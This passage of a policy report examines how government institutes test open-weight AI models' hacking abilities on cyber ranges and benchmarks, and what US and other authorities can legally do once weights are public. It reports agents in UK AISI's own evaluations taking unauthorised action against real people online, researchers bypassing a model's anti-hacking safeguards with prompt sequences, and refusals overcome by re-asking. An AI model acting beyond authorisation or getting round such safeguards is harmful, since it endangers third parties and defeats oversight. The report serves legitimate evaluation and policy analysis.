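A model that does well on short tasks may still fail to complete a long attack, so both institutes also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks containing real software and deliberate weaknesses. The range with the most published results, The Last Ones, imitates a small corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence. UK AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

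The institutes report the average number of steps completed as well as the number of full successes, which helps distinguish a model that fails at the first obstacle from one that nearly finishes. However, the average doesn't show why a model failed. UK AISI cautions that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep to a plan for that long. An attacker could get round a planning problem by having a person take over where the model stalls, so a model with a low average may still be useful to a skilled human.

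Such tests need careful containment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents in the institute's own cyber evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online.

### Token budgets and repeated runs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an agent that can use more of them has more time to try things. The testers have to set a limit. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each run on the range. CAISSI allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task and a million "weighted" tokens for each CTF-Archive problem. It calculates the weighted figure as

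weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input has a low weight because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads a million new ones and sends 20 million in total has used 930,000 weighted tokens, just under the limit.

A token limit that is too low makes a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI has found that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. In the open-weight study, the institute checked for this by running its full set of short tasks with 50 million tokens each, twenty times the normal limit. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as it had under the normal limit. An attacker with a valuable target may well use more tokens than either institute does.

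Repeating a test matters because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. UK AISI made five attempts at each short task and ten runs on the range for each model. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate of about 0.3% to 45%. An official can conclude from ten runs that the model is able to finish, but can learn little about how often to expect it. If the true rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten runs fail, and the testers could easily have reported that the model was unable to finish.

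### Modified copies

Attackers may remove the model's refusals, train it further or give it better tools, and no institute can test every version they might make.

Models' refusals have probably had little effect on the cyber results so far. CAISSI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals removed, but the unmodified model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks. It did refuse most of a separate set of openly malicious requests, so the wording of a task affects whether it refuses. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes declined UK AISI's reverse-engineering tasks, but the testers overcame this by asking again. When CAISSI measured the capabilities of closed models, it had the developers' outer filters switched off so that it could compare what the models themselves could do.

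Testers find it harder to allow for further training and better tools. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Attackers can keep improving a downloaded model for as long as they find it useful. A careful tester would therefore also run a copy with its refusals removed and a copy trained on attack tasks, and would retest older models when better agent software appears. Neither institute has published a cyber evaluation that does all this for an open-weight model.

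### Comparing models

A score means little until the testers know which other models reach it. CAISSI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Its version assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so the model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISSI fits these numbers to the results of many models on many tasks, then puts them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

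*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a score of 999 across five domains, including mathematics and hacking. The 199-point difference means that Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task are about 3.1 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

The method is useful because it can combine results from tests that not every model has taken. Its main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score, as if the same tasks were hardest for every model. Compared with the same closed models, GLM-5.2 did better on UK AISI's short tasks than on its cyber ranges, and a single score for cyber ability would hide this difference.

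UK AISI makes a more direct comparison. It looks for a closed model with results similar to the open-weight model's and counts the months between their release dates. This lag is the time open-weight models take to catch up.

### What the institutes have found

In late 2025, Chinese open-weight models were improving slowly at hacking. CAISSI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, to be only a modest improvement over an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber. The results from 2026 are much stronger.

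| Model | Weights released | Short tasks | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Similar closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 32% of CTF-Archive, estimated from a subset | Fewer steps than Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5, 5 months earlier (short tasks) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 39% of CTF-Archive; 21% on ExploitBench | Step 11 on average | Opus 4.6, 4 months earlier (short tasks); Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months earlier (ranges) |
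| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench | Step 17 on average; 1 of 10 runs completed | None named |

The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. One of the best two completed the range in six of its ten runs, and the other in seven. On ExploitBench, CAISSI measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment and 21% in CAISSI's own report two weeks earlier, so a gap of two or three points between models on this benchmark should carry little weight.

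UK AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It regards the 7-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few ranges. CAISSI estimates that GLM-5.2 is level with a model released four months earlier, which agrees with UK AISI's 4-month figure.

CAISSI reported a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that figure covers all five domains. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. CAISSI's figure is more believable because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and the developer could not have trained on two of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average general lag of only four months since January 2026. The lag therefore depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it,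 and a warning that includes a lag should name those tasks.

GLM-5.3 is the most important open-weight model since those tests. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights after testing with vetted security partners, and that the model has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on three H200 chips instead of the six needed for GLM-5.2, so more attackers could afford to run the model.

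CAISSI published an assessment on 17 September that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, finding the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). In tests by the company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result for an open model in the company's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.2 had solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks earlier in the year.

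Fasano and colleagues go further and liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks unaided. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they say in the same article that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, gives a less alarming estimate. Barry's index places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, which would date from about the start of 2026, before Mythos.

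### How much notice the lag gives defenders

The lag gives defenders a rough forecast. If a closed model comes out on date C and open weights trail by L months, comparable open weights should appear around C + L. Defenders who learn of the ability on date W then have C + L − W to prepare.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so C and W are the same day and defenders get the full lag of 4 to 7 months. That lag puts the release of comparable open weights between 7 August and 7 November. If Fasano and colleagues are right that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos, the forecast held, because its weights came out in late August, a little under five months after the announcement. By Barry's figures, GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos, and comparable weights would have been due in October or November. By mid-November, UK AISI had published no test of a later open-weight model that might settle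 whether the forecast held.

The same calculation gives defenders less time for a newer result. On 1 December, UK AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, which has no deliberately planted route. GPT-6 Astra existed by 28 September, when the institute published a different test of it. Counting from then, comparable open weights would arrive between late January and late April 2027. Defenders who first heard of the ability on 1 December would have about two to five months, because two months of the lag had passed before the result was published.

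These dates depend on the lag staying the same, but UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If that jump needed unusual amounts of computing, the lag could grow, and Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 may be an early sign of this. The dates also depend on somebody continuing to publish weights at this level. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that developers are becoming more cautious, and defenders would have longer if one stopped publishing. The forecast also assumes that models with equal test scores are equally useful to an attacker, and that attackers have no good access to the closed model in the meantime.

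The forecast gives officials advance notice only if they treat a closed model's results as a warning about future open-weight models, rather than waiting until the weights are public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, for example, but CAISSI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. By then, anyone could have been using the model for 31 days.

### Staff, money and time

Both institutes have usually published their results a few weeks after a model's release. CAISSI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after the weights were released. The institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared just a week after Moonshot AI launched the hosted version, but it used fewer tests.

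The computing for the tests themselves is cheap. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. The short tasks would cost at most about $400 per model at the GLM-5.2 rate, for 875 million tokens (70 tasks, five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt). These figures use developers' advertised prices, and UK AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers, so its actual costs may have differed. At these prices, an attacker's full attempt on a small network now costs less than hiring a consultant for an hour.

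Staff and test development account for most of the cost. According to IFP, CAISSI has $15 million for fiscal year 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads, so the whole sum would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

UK AISI is much larger than CAISSI. By its own account in 2025, it had funding of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the government's supercomputers. It had started the previous summer with just over 30 researchers. The difference in size shows in their cyber tests, since UK AISI builds its own ranges while CAISSI mostly adapts public benchmarks.

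IFP wants CAISSI to receive $84 million a year, which would pay for everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to the centre. The think tank argues that developers keep most knowledge of advanced AI to themselves, that few officials can interpret what does become public, and that surprises like Mythos will recur in other fields unless the government has its own experts. It describes the sum as similar to the budgets of comparable organisations and roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its total budget to testing AI as Britain does.

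A sceptic could answer that very little of this money would go on testing warnings. Running evaluations and monitoring AI developments account for $13.7 million of the total. The rest would cover items such as new evaluation methods, standards, international work and support staff. IFP also estimates that a "limited" centre, which could still run core cyber and biological tests on new American and foreign models, would cost $26 million. The administration had asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027 before Mythos appeared. Testing open-weight models would also duplicate some work, because companies such as Irregular can test the same files, and IFP concedes that industry is already good at general evaluations.

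The strongest arguments for funding above $27 million are speed and independence. CAISSI would need spare staff to test several models at once or repeat old tests on modified copies, and $13.7 million is small compared with the losses from one serious attack. Private testers may have customers or competitors among the developers they judge, as Anthropic's article on GLM-5.3 illustrates. But extra testing money would not help CISA pass on the results, and a larger CAISSI could produce more reports than defenders have time to use.

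### TRAINS and the NSA's classified benchmark

CAISSI draws on specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024, with the centre as chair. Its founding members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, Homeland Security and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. The agencies lend experts and facilities, develop tests together and carry out joint assessments.

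CISA's membership may be the taskforce's most useful feature for handling a cyber warning. CISA staff can learn test results without waiting for a public report, and can tell the testers which products matter to power companies or hospitals. However, membership did not get CISA early access to Mythos.

The NSA works separately on the classified cyber benchmark that its director uses to identify covered frontier models under EO 14409. Its tasks and threshold are secret. Secrecy helps because developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen, whereas anyone can download ExploitBench. The NSA can presumably also include flaws and defences that it could not describe in public.

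However, outsiders cannot check the result or compare it with anything. A developer told that its model exceeds the threshold learns little about why, and a network operator would probably learn nothing. CAISSI leads the US government's unclassified evaluations, so the government could end up with two judgements of the same model and be able to explain only one to the people who need to act.

### Real networks and real attackers

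The ranges are easier to attack than most carefully defended company networks. The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route that works. NIST therefore limits its conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended networks where the attacker already has a foothold. The finding is still serious because many clinics, schools and small utilities have networks of roughly this kind.

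Tests on real software have been more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* includes open-ended research on real targets, where Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified successes. GLM-5.2 had also failed to turn its research into a working result.

UK AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range to test models in more realistic conditions. It imitates a research company's network, with separate zones for office, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The models started with network access but no passwords, and had to take over the research systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost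 of $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

Even this range had no human defenders, and UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' password protections because it ran badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an easier start than the designers intended. Zorz adds that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Most of the tests described here don't measure this either, because they test what a model does alone. A high score is good evidence that a model would help a novice, who could not otherwise have carried out the attack, but experts might gain a lot from a model that scores poorly or gain little from one that scores well.

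An institute's own tests, including those on a range, can show what a model could do for someone who chose to use it, but not whether criminals will use it. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a security commentator's review of another benchmark, Sanabria (2026) argued in September that most attackers want easy money and still make it from flaws that are years old. Sanabria had seen them use AI for phishing messages, copied websites and parts of attacks, but had seen little sign that they commonly used it to create attacks on unknown flaws, and expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job. To find out whether that has begun, an institute needs reports from police, security companies and the victims of attacks.

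## What US agencies can order once weights are public

Congress has passed no law specifically for what officials can order if CAISI confirms that a published model can break into a small company's network. Officials have to rely on older statutes about government computers, exports and foreign suppliers. These give them real power over federal agencies and over American companies that still hold a model privately, but much less over a file that anyone can download.

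### CAISSI and EO 14409

CAISI has no power to issue orders, so it can't make a developer answer questions or delay a release, or make a website remove weights. The Commerce Department created the centre, which still has no statute of its own. A draft bill from June 2026 would "formally establish" it and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The centre's guidelines would still be voluntary under the bill.

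In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies report safety tests of their largest models. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025. A president could presumably reimpose the requirement while Congress keeps the act in force, but the companies' test results would add little for a model that CAISI can already download and test.

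EO 14409 did not fill the gap in agencies' authority. Under section 3(c), the order's frontier-model section cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause limits only the frontier-model section, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

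Officials can also apply informal pressure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that missed the deadline. An American developer that wants good relations with Washington will probably comply anyway, but a Chinese publisher of open weights has much less reason to.

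### CISA's directives and subpoenas

CISA's strongest power is over other federal agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 allows the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey, and emergency directives for more urgent threats. These powers do not extend to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. The law covers threats that officials know of or reasonably suspect, so a credible capability warning could probably justify a directive before any attack.

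EO 14409 required CISA to release directives and other guidance by 2 July. CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the order. The directive requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). It builds on a 2019 directive that gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and a 2021 directive that set deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

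According to Inside Privacy, CISA cited AI as one reason for the change because of its effect on the number of flaws found and the time left to fix them. The directive therefore meets the order's first aim of strengthening civilian federal systems. It does not meet the other two, which were to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them.

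Private companies do not have to follow the directive. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the directive does not directly bind even federal contractors, although agencies must review their contracts with companies that run government systems. CISA's acting director could only encourage everyone else to follow it.

CISA could also use a directive to keep a dangerous model off agency computers. The Department of Homeland Security used one in 2017 to order agencies to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. A ban would make sense if testers found a backdoor in the weights, but it would not stop a criminal from running the model elsewhere and using it to attack an agency.

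Congress gave CISA the power to subpoena private companies in a defence law passed at the start of 2021, but only to identify and warn the owners of vulnerable devices. For example, if CISA scans the internet and finds a vulnerable industrial controller that seems to belong to a power or water company, it can see the controller's internet address but not the owner's name. It can then subpoena the internet provider for the customer's identity and basic contact details, and must notify the owner within seven days of getting them. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices, and home computers and phones are excluded.

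If CISA is warned that a model can attack a particular type of controller, it could look for exposed units, use its subpoena power to identify the owners, and notify them. But the owners may ignore the notice. CISA also can't use the subpoena to get a developer's test results or a list of people who downloaded a model.

Some private operators answer to regulators that can impose cybersecurity requirements. The Transportation Security Administration has issued security directives to pipeline companies since the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and the electricity grid has mandatory cybersecurity standards. Regulation is weaker for water companies. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of their water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued.

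### The Anthropic export-control case

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could get a hosted model switched off within hours. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations for cyber defence.

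Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using a series of prompts, they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that officials decided to cut off access and Trump approved the decision.

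The Commerce Department's letter, which reached Anthropic on 12 June, told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

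The government never published the letter or its legal basis. The most likely source of authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department enforces through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover technology as well as physical goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter.

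It had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because earlier letters usually concerned particular customers. Rozenshtein also doubts that using a model remotely is an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic complied, so no court had to decide the question.

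#### What the two sides disputed

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement that evening. It described the findings as minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

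Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and largely supported Anthropic. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted in code themselves, and had found nothing new in real software. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Moussouris called the government's response out of line with the report. Anthropic supplied the copy Moussouris read, so this assessment is not wholly independent, but nobody has published evidence of a more serious finding.

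Anthropic's later tests also made the bypass look minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the government shut down a hosted model over something people could also do with a model from a leading Chinese publisher of open weights.

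#### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that 18 days had passed since the withdrawal.

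Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report significant bypasses promptly.

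The order arguably worked, since the government got a better filter and several useful promises in under three weeks, but it did a lot of harm over what may have been a small problem. Allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems lost access along with everyone else. In Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the government needs the power to block models in extraordinary situations but must use it under clear rules. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, so people understandably suspected favouritism.

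### Why the same letter would not work on public weights

The order worked because Anthropic still held the weights of both models. If Anthropic had published them on 9 June, the letter three days later could have closed only the company's own service.

The law is also an obstacle, because the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is already "published", meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. The regulations list posting on a public website as a form of publication, so weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face would normally be exempt. A developer whose licence restricts redistribution might have a weaker claim to the exemption.

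The Biden administration exempted published weights from the first export controls on AI models, which it issued in January 2025. The controls covered only the weights of the most powerful closed models. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

The exclusion for published material is set by regulation, so the Commerce Department could narrow it. It has already made exceptions for some encryption software and some computer files that automated machines can use to make guns. A similar exception for dangerous weights could make it illegal for an American developer to keep offering them for download. It would not affect copies already abroad, and it would give the department little power over a Chinese developer.

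An order has a much better chance of working before publication. Suppose an American company plans to post its weights on Friday, and CAISI's test results alarm officials on Wednesday. Because the weights are still private, the Commerce Department could require a licence before any foreigner receives them. A public upload reaches the whole world, so this requirement would in effect stop the release. Imposing the same requirement the following Monday would achieve very little, because people abroad could already have downloaded the weights.

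A court might strike down even the Wednesday letter if the company sued. The company could argue that the regulations leave owners free to publish their own unclassified technology, and no court appears to have decided whether that applies to model weights. The letter might also be easier to defend for a biological finding than for a cyber one, because Just Security describes the power to send such letters as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

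### Controls on foreign technology

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology may be more relevant than its export controls. A 2019 executive order lets the department ban or restrict buying, importing, installing or using information technology from companies subject to a "foreign adversary", a group that includes China and Russia. In 2024 the department used this power to ban Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States or updating it for American customers.

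The department could try something similar with a Chinese model, for example by barring American companies from building it into their products or American cloud companies from offering it. The restriction on cloud companies would probably hinder attackers more, because many people who want to use a model as large as GLM-5.2 lack the chips to run it and will rent access to a hosted copy. Attackers could still use a cloud company in another country, or rent chips and load the model themselves, but this would be more trouble and might cost more.

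A ban on using a model, though, generally affects people who obey the law. It is well suited to a model that endangers its own users, for example through a hidden backdoor, but it does little to stop criminals from using a model to attack others. It could also do harm, because small companies use cheap open-weight models to look for flaws in their own software.

The order is also open to legal challenge because it relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict the import or export of "informational materials". Judges cited this limit in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. The government would argue that model weights that run hacking tools are a product, and a developer would answer that they are information people share for free. It is hard to predict which side would win. In any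 case, the power does not apply to American models such as Beam.

### Hosting sites and free speech

Officials could instead ask the sites that distribute weights to take them down. Nothing prevents an agency from sending evidence to Hugging Face, an American company, and asking it to remove a model. The request would have to come soon after the release, before users had uploaded copies to other sites, including Chinese ones.

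Officials may ask a company to remove a model, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they cannot threaten regulatory action to make private companies suppress someone else's speech. An agency would need a statute to compel removal, and no statute clearly authorizes an agency to order a model taken down because of what it can do. Congress has passed takedown laws for other material, such as a 2025 law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a victim reports them.

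Courts would also have to decide whether publishing weights counts as speech. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software online. A federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

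Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers as a programmer can by reading code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on posting it, because of what the program did when someone ran it. The government would rely on that reasoning. Its best chance would be a narrow order covering one model, supported by test results showing that the model gives real help with a serious weapon. A general licensing rule for publishing weights would be much easier to challenge.

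Even a court victory can come too late to keep information secret. In 1979 the government got an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

### The bills before Congress

Three major bills would give the government new powers over advanced AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of these powers would work best before a model is released.

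#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has had two versions, and Rep. Lori Trahan leads the current one. The July version contains the most detailed emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's deployment, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

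The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover publishing weights because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. A developer under an emergency order would therefore probably have to take down its own upload, but the order would bind nobody else.

Three of the bill's definitions could also make the power hard to use against an open-weight model:

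- The bill has the same threshold as California's SB 53, 10^26 training operations, and so the same gap for efficiently trained models.
- The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that helped criminals break into hundreds of small clinics might never cause one incident of that size.
- For weapons, the risk must come from assistance that is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that once its weights are public, or a rival's comparable weights are, the assistance is public too. Another clause suggests that Congress did not intend this, but lawyers would certainly try the argument.

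The bill is more helpful before a release. It treats publishing the weights of a hosted model as a substantial change, which would require the developer to publish a new report on the model's risks. The July version would also have made its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably have ruled out another letter like the one to Anthropic if officials justified it on those grounds.

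#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which developers would need approval before releasing advanced models. They say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, even though EO 14409 disclaims licensing. Requiring a licence could prevent an American developer from releasing a dangerous model, but it would not help once somebody had published the weights without one.

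The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would place government testers inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also want emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That authority would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models could match today's best closed models in less than half that time if the lag stays at four to seven months.

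The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability can still apply after the weights are public, and it might make developers more cautious about publishing. But if an attacker deliberately uses a model to break into a hospital, the break-in is not clearly an unintended action by the model.

A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order would work only on a hosted model. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all these bills will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.

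### Should Congress add powers that apply after release?

The best argument for such powers is that partial measures can still help. An order to hosting sites and cloud companies in the first day or two would make a large model harder to get for people who cannot run it themselves and give defenders some time. A statute could also require evidence, set time limits and give developers a right to go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections in writing when it received the letter in June. It says it supports a power to block unsafe models under a fair statutory process.

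Opponents can reply that determined attackers would keep their copies while defenders and researchers lost theirs. A public order would also show people which model was worth finding. American developers would have to obey it while Chinese developers could mostly ignore it, which could make the open-weight field even more dependent on China. The June case shows how a president might use an emergency power against a company that is out of favour.

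The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, earlier tried to avoid choosing between these positions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about open weights, compare it with set thresholds and restrict them only if the risks justified it. This is a sensible way to decide how to treat future models, but it works badly for the model that crosses the threshold, because people may already have downloaded it by the time the government has the evidence.

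The case for letting agencies delay a release is therefore much stronger than the case for letting them undo one. Emergency orders to hosting sites and cloud companies might still be worthwhile for the most dangerous findings, especially biological ones, where even a few days could matter. Such an order should expire quickly unless the government can show a court that the model is still hard to get.

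For cyberattacks, Congress might achieve more by letting CISA give orders to potential victims. CISA can order a federal agency to patch a flaw, but it can only advise a water company with the same flaw. Emergency directives for critical infrastructure would work however many copies of the model were in circulation. They would also be expensive, since a small utility with no security staff couldn't obey an order to patch within three days unless somebody paid for help.

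## What British, European and other national bodies can do

Governments outside the United States cannot recall published weights either, but their legal powers vary widely. The European Union has a law that covers AI models directly, and several countries can order power and water companies to protect themselves, which CISA cannot do. Britain's testing body is one of the best in the world but has no legal powers.

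### What UK AISI and the NCSC can require

UK AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release. Ministers created it inside a government department without legislation, and DSIT's founding paper made even the institute's channels for sharing information voluntary. The NCSC is in much the same position, since it can advise a hospital to disconnect a machine but the hospital can ignore the advice.

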